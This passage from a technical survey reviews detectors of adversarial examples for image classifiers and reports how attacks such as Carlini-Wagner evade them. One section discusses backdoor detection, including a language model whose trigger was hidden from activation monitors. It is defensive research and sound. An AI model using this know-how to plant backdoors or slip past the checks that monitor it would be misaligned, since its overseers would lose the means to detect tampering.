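J_e is the usual classification error on clean images, averaged over the members. J_a is the average agreement between pairs of members on images with random noise added, measured by the dot product of their probability lists. Minimising J pushes the members to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on noisy ones. The loss doesn't reward correct labels on noisy images, so it penalises agreement on the right label as much as agreement on a wrong one.

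At test time, each member ranks the classes from most to least likely, starting at 0. The detector adds up the five ranks of each class and takes the smallest total as its score. The score is 0 when all five members rank the same class first. The detector rejects an image if the score exceeds 2 for handwritten digits or 5 for CIFAR-10.

The paper doesn't discuss how this score treats a tie between two classes. Suppose all five members rank classes 4 and 9 as their top two but disagree about the order. The two totals add up to 5, so the smaller one is at most 2, and the detector accepts the image on either dataset. It rejects an image only when the members' preferences are spread over three or more classes, so it doesn't test for closeness to an ordinary two-way boundary.

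Bagnall and colleagues report that the detector catches 68.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. The attacker has full access to the ensemble and attacks the sum of the members' logits, but does not try to avoid detection. The table gives the other CIFAR-10 results for comparison. Its last column is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy on accepted images.

| Input | Flagged | Accepted with a wrong label |
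|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| FGSM, full access | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative attack, full access | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change), full access | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, full access | 68.1% | 29.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, parameters unknown | 63.6% | 33.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, unaware attacker | 6.4% | 46.8% |

Against the unaware attacker, the detector flags 6.4% of attacked images and 4.6% of clean ones, so it barely distinguishes them. This attacker, who knows the least, also does more damage than the one with full access, despite making smaller changes. Some of the missed detections are excusable, because about half of the unaware attacker's images failed to fool the ensemble. The other half got past the detector with wrong labels on which the ensemble's members largely agreed.

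The ensemble did worse when the attack's confidence setting, kappa, was raised. At a kappa of 250, the unaware attack left the ensemble with an accuracy of 9.6% and a detection rate of 7.0%, so at least 83% of the images were both accepted and misclassified. Bagnall and colleagues object that the changes to the images were very large, with an average L2 size of 3.3. That is fair, but size alone doesn't explain why the detector missed these images, since it caught most of those from the full-access attack, whose changes averaged 2.3.

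The training also made the members oversensitive. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, most of which the ensemble would have labelled correctly. A camera in poor light could regularly produce such images.

Bagnall and colleagues also tried an iterative attack that rewarded agreement among the ensemble's members. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but more images kept their correct label, so the share that were both misclassified and undetected stayed at about half.

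The survey misdescribed the literature, but on this evidence it was mostly right about the difficulty. The models in an ensemble can learn to disagree on random noise and still agree on an adversarial example, because random noise seldom contains the fragile patterns that a deliberate attack exploits.

### Making members differ where it counts

A more direct approach is to train the members so that their gradients point in different directions. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tested this on handwritten digits in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained eight pairs of small networks to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. An iterative attack on one member of a parallel pair also fooled its partner in about 92% of cases (the median over the pairs), compared with about 17% for the perpendicular pairs. The attack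 could change each pixel by up to 1.0, more than three times the usual limit for this dataset, so the lower rate is not due to a weak attack. The experiment does not show whether the method works on larger images and networks, and Adam and colleagues say it is unclear how to balance perpendicular gradients against accuracy.

They also built a detector from an ordinary classifier and a triplet network, which learns to place images of the same class close together and compares a new image with stored examples. The detector raises an alarm if the two models' probabilities for the classifier's label differ by 0.4 or more. In one test, 1,060 FGSM images made for the classifier also fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70 of them because the two models usually made different mistakes. Most published transfer rates count any wrong label as a success, so they overstate the harm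 to a disagreement test, which fails only when the models give the same wrong label. The detector also raised false alarms on about 9% of clean digits.

Perpendicular gradients protect only against an attacker who targets only one member. Adam and colleagues point out that an iterative attack can fool two such members by alternating between them. They observed this in a network that switched at random between different sets of cleaning modules. Carlini-Wagner examples made for the undefended network fooled the switching network in 14.0% of cases, while examples made for the switching network fooled it in 98.4%.

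Variety may also come from how the models are trained or which features they rely on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues observe that attacks can transfer poorly between two networks with the same architecture when only one has had adversarial training, which suggests pairing a standard member with an adversarially trained one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study collections of models that are equally accurate but rely on different features, and find that attacks on one often fail on others. Most of their models are decision trees and linear models, for which such collections are much easier to construct. They also find that anyone who can inspect a more varied collection can learn more about its training data.

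Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, compares networks' activations instead of their labels. Several student networks are trained only on clean images to reproduce the activations of a fixed teacher network, and the detector score is the distance between the students' output and the teacher's. The students should match the teacher well on inputs like their training images and poorly on others, so the detector can flag an input even when every network would give it the same label. The method outperformed detectors from other families on two of four image datasets and performed about as well on the other two when the changes were large. It remained effective against an informed attacker on two of the four datasets, and every detector in the comparison failed on the other two. The method relies on how far an input is from the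 training data, rather than on whether it lies between several boundaries, as earlier methods do.

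## Distance between an input's activations and those of the training data

Metric methods, the largest family in Lust and Condurache's table of adversarial example detectors, share a basic procedure:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record their activations at one or more layers.
2. Run the new input through the network and record its activations and its label.
3. Measure how far the new activations are from the recorded ones, usually from those of the predicted class.

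If the network labels an altered 7 as a 1, the detector compares the image's activations with those of the 1s in the training data. This comparison doesn't use the logit gap, so the detector can still flag an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

### From pixels to activations

An early statistical test worked directly on the inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a batch of inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar inputs and close to 0 for two very different ones. If x and x′ are training inputs and y and y′ are inputs from the batch, then

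MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y).

The result is zero if inputs resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own. Resampling the data shows how large a value chance alone would produce. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, 50 adversarial examples were often enough to detect them confidently.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. The test also needs a batch with many adversarial inputs. In a stream with 100 adversarial inputs per million, a batch of 50 contains an average of 0.005.

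The argument for the test is that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But a batch made up only of natural digits that the network misreads would also be unusual, even though each digit on its own might look normal.

Carlini and Wagner found that the test also missed the examples from their own, stronger attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it. Researchers have continued to work on statistical tests, for instance in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *USAD* (2026), but most detectors of single inputs now use activations.

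Small changes are hard to detect from pixel-space distances because natural images differ so much from one another. If two unrelated 32 by 32 colour images differ by 0.25 at each of their 3,072 values, the L2 distance between them is 13.9, whereas shifting every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.74. An altered image of a cat is still much closer to the original than to any other image, so its neighbours in pixel space hardly change. The same alteration has a large effect near the network's output because it moves the activations across the boundary between two classes.

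### Kernel density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that natural images lie in a thin region of input space, called the data manifold, and that an adversarial change pushes an image off it. They measure density in the network's last hidden layer because they expect the manifold to be simpler in deeper layers.

Let φ(x) be the activations of input x in that layer, and let X_t be the training images of the predicted class t. The density score is

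K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the images xᵢ in X_t.

A low total suggests that the input may be adversarial. With σ set to 1, three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, for a total of 1.17. If the distances are 2, 2.5 and 3 instead, the total is 0.02.

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A value that is too small leaves gaps in the density between training images, where even clean inputs look strange, while one that is too large hides the differences between inputs. The best value varies a lot between datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, chose 3.79 for handwritten digits and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

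Feinman and colleagues combined the density score with the dropout score from the previous section using logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each score. The combined detector had an overall AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits, 90.2% on photographs of house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Some of the unattacked images in these tests contained random noise, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from noise.

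Other researchers got very different results for kernel density on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues measured an AUC of 91.4% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the method worked on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of their adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original images. The studies used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used a version that limits the number of altered pixels and makes fairly large changes, with an average L2 size of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises the L2 size. A good result against "the Carlini-Wagner attack" may therefore apply to only one version of it.

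### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in activation space alike. However, the activations of a class may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes these differences into account:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

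Here f(x) is the list of activations, μ_c is the average activation of training images in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how activations vary around their class averages. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An input 3 units from the class average in the first direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is typical. An input only 0.5 units away in the second direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25. Euclidean distance would rank the first input as farther away.

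There is also a mathematical reason to expect this distance to add something to the softmax probability. Suppose the activations of each class have a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and all classes are equally common. The log-probability of class c is then, apart from a constant,

−½ d_c² = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f,

where d_c is the distance to class c. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains has exactly the form of a network's last layer: a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The logit gap is half the difference between the squared distances to the two nearest classes, and it contains no information about how far the input is from both.

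For example, take a single activation with a variance of 1 and class averages at −2 and 2:

| Activation | Logit gap | Squared distance to the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 64 |

An activation of 10 produces by far the most confident prediction, but it is also the least like the training data.

The derivation doesn't prove that real activations are normally distributed, because other distributions can lead to the same softmax. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest average activations by Mahalanobis distance, and matched the accuracy of the network's softmax.

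The full detector adds two steps. It shifts the input slightly in the direction that reduces the distance before measuring the distance again, and it combines the measurements from several layers in a weighted sum. In a test on out-of-distribution inputs, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the plain distance at the last layer detected 54.5% of them, and the full detector detected 96.4%.

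On Carlini-Wagner examples made from CIFAR-10 images, the full detector had an AUC of 95.8% with a ResNet. The paper's introduction presents this figure as a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUC. In the same comparison, a detector that combined kernel density with the softmax probability had an AUC of 55.9%.

One weakness is measuring the distance to the nearest class instead of the predicted one. An altered 7 may still be close to ordinary 7s at an early layer, so it gets a normal score there even though the network later labels it a 1.

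### The labels of the nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for this kind of conflict at every layer. It finds the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to the input's, then counts how many have a label other than the one under consideration. The table shows a hypothetical example for the altered 7 in a four-layer network.

| Layer | Neighbours labelled 7 | Neighbours labelled 1 | Other neighbours |
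|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 2 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 180 disagree with the label 1 and 135 disagree with the label 7. The method judges whether these counts are high by comparing them with counts for clean images set aside for calibration. Each candidate label gets a p-value, the share of calibration images with at least as many neighbours that disagree with their true label. If 6 of 750 calibration images have 135 or more such neighbours, the label 7 gets a p-value of 0.8%.

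The method outputs the label with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility. Here it would correct the network's answer to 7, but with a credibility of only 0.8%, so a detector that rejects predictions with credibility below 5% would still flag the image.

If the calibration images are representative, rejecting predictions with a credibility below 5% flags at most about 5% of clean images. But 750 calibration images can't establish a false positive rate much below 1 in 750, and a system in which attacks are rare may need a lower rate.

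Papernot and McDaniel report that existing attacks produced adversarial examples with low credibility. Ambiguous clean images also have low credibility, so the score doesn't separate the two. Another drawback is that the method measures similarity by the cosine, which compares the directions of two lists of activations but not their lengths. If an attack made the activations of a wrong class larger without changing their proportions, the neighbours would stay the same.

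### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space with m dimensions, volume grows in proportion to the radius raised to the power m. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 on a flat surface and by 8 in ordinary space. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backwards from the distances to an estimate of m. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, then

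LID(x) = −1 / ((1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)).

If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the LID is the negative reciprocal of that, about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.080 and the LID is about 12.5.

The farthest neighbour is equally far from both inputs. The first input lies among its neighbours, which are at all distances. The second lies outside its neighbours, with nothing nearby and several at almost the same distance. Doubling the radius would bring in about three times as many neighbours at the first input's LID of 1.7, and nearly 6,000 times as many at the second's LID of 12.5.

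On this account, natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold. An attack can alter every pixel independently, so it is likely to move an image off the manifold into a region with many more dimensions, where its neighbours may come from several classes. Density might not reveal this change. In a two-dimensional example from Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 at the normal point and 4.36 at the adversarial one.

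Unlike kernel density, LID doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves it unchanged, so an input can be very far from the training data without having a high LID. LID also doesn't depend on the predicted label.

The detector compares each input with a random batch of 100 clean training images. At every layer, it computes the LID from the 20 or 30 nearest images, and a logistic regression combines the results. A fifth of the batch is not a very local neighbourhood. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable with so few images, and they rely on the logistic regression to compensate.

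LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.9% for Carlini-Wagner examples and 82.4% for FGSM examples. Lee and colleagues tested LID on the same dataset with two other networks, and its AUC for Carlini-Wagner examples was 80.1% on one and 82.2% on the other. Comparisons between detectors are therefore more informative within a paper than across papers.

### Separated classes and a fair reference sample

All of these methods need activations that separate the classes. If ordinary 1s and 7s overlap in the chosen layer, an altered 7 will be close to the 1s whether or not the attack has moved it. This overlap may not lower the network's accuracy on clean images, because later layers may still separate the classes.

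These detectors also need reference images that represent the clean inputs the system will receive. If every 7 in the training data lacks a crossbar, the network may produce unusual activations for a 7 that has one, and a detector built on the same data will then flag it. Replacing a camera could have a similar effect on many images at once.

Errors in the reference data can also make a detector too tolerant. Suppose 99 activations have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and one faulty value of 30 joins them. The variance rises to 9.9, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation of 4 falls from 16 to 1.4.

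In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this problem by estimating the covariance from the most tightly grouped subset of the data. A second version discards individual activations instead of whole images. They also let the covariance differ between classes, because they regard Lee and colleagues' shared matrix as too restrictive. In one of their tests, the method separated human answers from answers by ChatGPT-5.4 with an AUC of 96.9%. This result supports using Mahalanobis distance in general, but the test used machine-written text rather than adversarial examples.

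It's unclear how often faulty reference data make detection worse in practice. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on only a few CIFAR-10 images, or with some of the labels replaced at random, their detector still detected out-of-distribution inputs well.

### Calibration on known attacks

Several of these detectors also need adversarial examples for training. Lee and colleagues' detector and LID both weight the layers using a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images. In the main experiments, the calibration images and the test images came from the same attack, an advantage a defender would rarely have.

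Lee and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with detectors calibrated only on FGSM. The table shows AUCs for a DenseNet, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the figure for calibration on the attack being tested, then the figure for calibration on FGSM.

| Detector | Basic iterative attack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax probability | 96.8% → 3.1% | 68.1% → 68.3% | 58.7% → 53.2% |
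| LID | 99.7% → 94.6% | 85.1% → 70.9% | 80.1% → 71.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% → 99.5% | 83.4% → 83.4% | 87.3% → 88.0% |

An AUC of 3.1% is much worse than guessing. In about 97% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the detector rated the attacked image less suspicious. The scores still separate the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

Ma and colleagues tested the dropout score on an iterative attack that continues for 50 steps and probably ends well past the boundary. The AUC was 97.3% when the detector was calibrated on the same attack and 2.7% when it was calibrated on FGSM. FGSM usually makes predictions less certain, so the logistic regression calibrated on it rated uncertain predictions as more likely to be adversarial. The longer attack made predictions more certain than those for clean images, so the detector rated the attacked images as less likely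 to be adversarial than the clean ones. The output of a logistic regression on a single score can only rise or only fall as the score increases, so it can't flag both unusually uncertain and unusually certain predictions.

Kernel density alone, calibrated on FGSM, still had an AUC of 89.7% on the long attack, so the reversal seems to come from the scores that depend on closeness to the boundary. The softmax probability probably has the same effect in Lee and colleagues' table.

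Mahalanobis distance holds up best in the table, but it did worse in other tests. With a ResNet trained on house numbers, its AUC on DeepFool fell from 95.7% to 72.2% when it was calibrated on FGSM instead. LID's AUC on the basic iterative attack fell from 96.9% to 55.8% with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Papernot and McDaniel's method avoids this problem because it needs only clean images for calibration.

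### Confident errors

Distance from the training data could catch confident errors because attacks often keep increasing the loss after the activations reach those of the wrong class. In the example with class averages at −2 and 2, an attack might continue to 10, where the logit gap is 40 and no training image has similar activations.

Feinman and colleagues compared two versions of the basic iterative attack on CIFAR-10. The first stopped as soon as the label changed, and the second continued well past that point. They then compared each adversarial example with its original image.

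| Change from the original image | Stops at the label change | Continues past it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher dropout uncertainty | 83.4% | 4.0% |
| Lower kernel density | 76.4% | 98.8% |

With the longer attack, the dropout score became useless as a warning of uncertainty, while the density score became more reliable. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern for density on CIFAR-10, where the AUC rose from 68.4% for an attack that stopped early to 98.7% for one that continued. Part of the improvement may reflect larger changes to the images. In Feinman and colleagues' experiment, the changes had an average L2 size of 2.14 for the longer attack and 0.48 for the shorter one. On handwritten digits, however, the longer attack lowered the density in 90.5% of cases, compared with 98.0% for the shorter one.

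An attack doesn't have to overshoot, though. In the same example, the Carlini-Wagner attack with kappa set to 8 would stop at an activation of 2, which is the average for the wrong class. The logit gap would be large, but the Mahalanobis distance would be zero. Real networks have many activations, and the others may still be unusual, but the attack can succeed even if they aren't, because the label depends only on the logits.

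When Feinman and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, the density for the true class fell as the attack progressed and the density for the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the point where the label changed. The researchers expected adversarial examples to move towards the wrong class's manifold without reaching it. They noted that an example very close to that manifold and far from the boundary would be hard to detect, because its density and dropout uncertainty would both look normal.

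Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile patterns gives a reason to expect such cases. If an attack adds patterns that the network learned from real images of the wrong class, some of the resulting activations should resemble those of real images in that class. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of their CIFAR-10 adversarial examples had higher density than the original images, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

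An activation test can catch or miss a confident error, depending on where the attack stops. A test that detects attacks that overshoot the wrong class's activations may still miss attacks that stop among them. Ma and colleagues left attack confidence to future work, and LID turned out to lose accuracy as that confidence, set by kappa, rises.

### Comparing how predictions respond to changes in the weights

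Some recent work tries to avoid the problem by comparing something other than activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how the network's loss on different inputs responds to small changes in its weights. Suppose the network recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings. If a change to the weights disturbs its response to wings, its loss on both pictures should rise. If it labels a third picture "aeroplane" for some other reason, its loss on that picture should respond differently.

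The method draws many slightly altered versions of the network's weights. For each version, it records the loss on a set of trusted images and on the new input, treating the network's prediction as the new input's correct label. The detector score is higher the less the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted images. For image classifiers, the method averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average, since a clean image needs to resemble only one class.

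Keenan and colleagues report an AUC of 98.2% on PGD and 88.8% on Square, a random-search attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. They call their evidence on adversarial examples preliminary. Most of their experiments concern backdoors, hidden rules that someone plants in a network during training so that a particular trigger changes its output.

The backdoor experiments show how activation distances can fail. In one, a language model answered normally unless a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected the triggered inputs with an AUC of 55.4%, close to chance, while the new method reached 98.2%. In another, the model had been trained to make its activations for triggered and normal inputs hard to tell apart. Mahalanobis distance scored 66.0%, the best of the other activation methods 91.0%, and the new method 100%.

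These results may not hold for adversarial examples. Keenan and colleagues argue that a planted backdoor must depend on directions in the weights that barely affect normal predictions, because otherwise it would noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. An adversarial example needs no planted rule and may instead work by adding fragile patterns that the network also uses for clean images. In that case, changes in the weights could affect its loss much as they affect the loss on clean images. The high AUC on PGD suggests that the effects often differ, but it doesn't show whether they would still differ for an attack that stops once the input's activations are among those of the wrong class.

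The method also takes much more compute, since it needs many runs of the network and many gradient calculations, while an activation test usually needs a single run. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation test first, with a low threshold, and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. This would reduce false alarms, but it couldn't catch confident errors that the first test had accepted.

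## How activations change from layer to layer

An altered 7 can pass any test of where activations lie in the last layer if its activations there lie among those of ordinary 1s. But as in the nearest-neighbour example of the previous section, its activations may resemble those of ordinary 7s in the first layers and switch to resembling those of 1s only near the output. The activations of most clean inputs settle on one class earlier. A layer-path test checks for the late switch, which can show even when the final logit gap is 20.

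A test of how activations change from layer to layer depends on the order of the layers. Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method also compares several layers, but it counts the disagreeing neighbours across all of them, so shuffling the layers would not change its score.

### Following the class at each layer

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, turn the idea into a detector in five steps:

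1. Run clean images that the classifier did not train on through the network, and record the activations at every layer.
2. Reduce each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
3. At each layer, give every image the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. Each image then has a sequence of labels, one per layer.
4. For each layer i after the first, calculate Pᵢ, the share of clean images whose label differs from the one at the layer before.
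5. For a new input, add log Pᵢ wherever the label changes and log(1 − Pᵢ) wherever it stays the same. A low total means an unusual path.

Suppose that in a six-layer network the label changes for 30% of clean images between the first two layers, then for 20%, 10%, 3% and 1% over the next four steps.

| Input | Labels at layers 1 to 6 | Probability of the path | Total of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
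| Clean 7 | 9, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.207 | −1.6 |
| Altered 7, late switch | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 0.015 | −4.2 |
| Altered 7, early switch | 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.121 | −2.1 |
| Clean 4 that the network labels 9 | 4, 9, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 0.002 | −6.4 |

The first two inputs each change label once, but the late change makes the altered 7's path about 14 times less likely. The calculation doesn't use the logit gap. With a threshold of −4, the detector would catch the altered 7 that switches late, miss the one that switches early, and wrongly flag the clean 4.

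On handwritten digits, Katzir and Elovici report an AUC of 91% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 92%, or 95% after they removed images the network misclassified even without an attack. The abstract gives only the higher CIFAR-10 figure. Misclassified images made up 6.3% of the clean images but 30% to 40% of the false alarms. Their labels often changed in the last ten layers, much like those of attacked images, so the test still flags some clean inputs near the boundary.

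They used no other attack and didn't compare the detector with any other. They chose the threshold using Carlini-Wagner examples, although this doesn't affect the AUC.

### Checking successive layers in pairs

Counting label changes ignores which classes are involved. A change from 7 to 1 counts the same as a change from 7 to 8, even if one of these changes is far more common in clean images. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) checks whether the combination of classes is typical of clean images.

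*NIC* gives the example of a small network with two classes, A and B. Inputs of class A activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer, then 6 and 7 in the next. Inputs of class B activate 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. An input of class A that has been altered so that the network labels it B activates 1, 2 and 3, then 7 and 8. Each set of neurons is normal by itself, but no clean input in the example activates the first set and then the second. Other attacks activate a normal set of neurons with abnormal strength, so *NIC* also checks the activation values within each layer.

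Modelling pairs of layers directly would be impractical because one of the networks in the experiments has a layer of 802,816 neurons. The researchers attach a small classifier to each layer and train it to predict the image's class from that layer alone, leaving the original network unchanged. With ten classes, each pair of successive layers gives 20 probabilities. A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that models the region occupied by a single kind of data, learns from clean images which combinations of these probabilities are normal. Other one-class support vector machines check the activation values, and the detector combines the outputs of all these machines.

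Suppose an early layer responds to beaks, wings, teeth and fur, and the next layer to two wings or four legs. A clean picture of a bird might look like a bat at the early layer and a bird at the next, so the detector should accept the sequence "bat, bird" but reject "dog, bird". Lust and Condurache write in their survey that larger differences between the layers' predictions make an error more likely, but in this example the detector has learned to accept the difference between "bat" and "bird".

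*NIC* reports detection rates above 90% for all eleven attacks in its tests, with false positive rates below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In the earlier stream of a million inputs, a rate of 15% would cause about 150,000 false alarms. The detector trains only on clean images, so no attack can appear in both training and testing. *NIC* compares it with LID, feature squeezing and two denoising methods, but not with Katzir and Elovici's path test. Some of the eleven attacks make obvious changes, such as adding black spots that imitate dirt on a lens, so the results cover more than small perturbations.

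### Trained detectors and gradient norms

According to Lust and Condurache, Metzen and colleagues (2017) attached small networks to the layers of an already trained classifier and trained them on clean and adversarial examples to tell the two apart by their activations. These networks can learn patterns that a fixed distance formula would miss.

The network attached to one of the middle layers worked best. This is roughly what we would expect if an altered 7 resembles ordinary 7s in the early layers and ordinary 1s at the end, with the clearest mismatch in between. However, each network takes its input from a single layer, so none of them tests how activations change from layer to layer. The survey's comparison table also lists the method among those that generalised poorly to attacks outside their training data.

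Lust and Condurache's 2020 detector uses information from every layer. It treats the network's prediction as the correct label, computes the loss, and measures the norm of the loss gradient with respect to each layer's weights. A large norm means that small changes to those weights would strongly affect the loss. A logistic regression combines the norms into a score. The method adds few parameters, which matters for hardware in cars.

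The difficulty is that these gradients almost vanish when a prediction is confident. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is

p − o,

where p is the list of softmax probabilities and o is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The gradient in every layer is proportional to the size of this difference. With two classes, its length is 0.17 at a logit gap of 2, 0.0095 at a gap of 5, and about 0.000000003 at a gap of 20. A detector that treats large norms as suspicious would rate the most confident errors as the safest inputs.

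Lust and Condurache add a smoothing step that may help detect confident errors. If smoothing removes the perturbation, the network's output favours 7 again, and comparing that output with the original label of 1 produces a large gradient. The detector's success on these errors would then depend on the smoothing rather than on the path. In the survey's table, the method is among those tested only on the attack types used to train it.

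### A few large shifts

A path can also be unusual because the effect of a perturbation grows abruptly at one layer. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measure this by comparing each image with an altered copy. If d_k is the average squared difference between their activations at layer k, the growth at the next layer is

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k.

The normal range for A_k came from images changed by random crops, flips and noise. Across twelve combinations of dataset and network, the growth exceeded this range at one or more layers for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. In the attacked images, the largest value made up 70% of the total growth on average.

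A defender doesn't have the unaltered original, so Yun and colleagues need a test that works on one image. In Recovery Testing, small networks learn from clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If the last activations of an altered 7 look like those of a 1, the reconstruction should also look like a 1, while the real activations at an earlier layer may still resemble those of a 7. With reconstruction errors e at n layers, the score is

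RT = (log n − H(softmax(e))) · log(mean of e),

where H is the entropy. The first factor is larger when one layer accounts for most of the error. For four layers with errors of 3, 3, 3 and 3, the score is 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same mean but give a score of about 1.5.

A second score, Logit-layer Testing, applies learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the activations. It multiplies the output change by the entropy of the original prediction to give more weight to inputs near the boundary. In a two-class problem, raising the logit gap from 2 to 10 reduces this weight by a factor of about 730, so the score will usually be lower for confident errors.

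The combined detector standardizes each score against clean images, then adds the squares, so unusually low scores count as suspicious too. This avoids the reversal that occurred with logistic regression in the previous section. But the detector can catch a confident error by its low score only if clean images rarely score that low.

The table shows AUCs on CIFAR-10. BEYOND is a detector that compares an image with transformed copies of it, using a separately trained network.

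| Attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | BEYOND | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 61.6% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 51.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 61.5% |
| AutoAttack | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.1% |
| Square | 85.4% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 59.5% |

Recovery Testing is the best of the four on three attacks but clearly weaker on Square, the random-search attack. Combining its score with that of Logit-layer Testing doesn't always help. On Square, the combined detector's AUC was 96.0%, lower than that of Logit-layer Testing alone. BEYOND is competitive throughout but adds about twelve times as many parameters as the classifier has, while the combined detector adds about one and a half times as many. Yun and colleagues trained their detector without adversarial examples, so it saw none of the test attacks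 in training. Their main comparison includes LID but omits the two earlier methods closest to theirs, NIC and Katzir and Elovici's test.

### Graphs of the network's activity

Two detectors from 2026 represent the layers as a graph and use a trained graph neural network to classify the graph as clean or adversarial. In *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026), each node is a neuron or channel with activations above a threshold, where a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter. The connections carry the classifier's weights. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, one image produces a graph of about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 connections.

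When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was at least 99.4% for each of six attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial examples. A detector trained on all six attacks together scored almost perfectly on each, but Ben Hmida and colleagues point out that this is no evidence of how well it would perform on unseen attacks.

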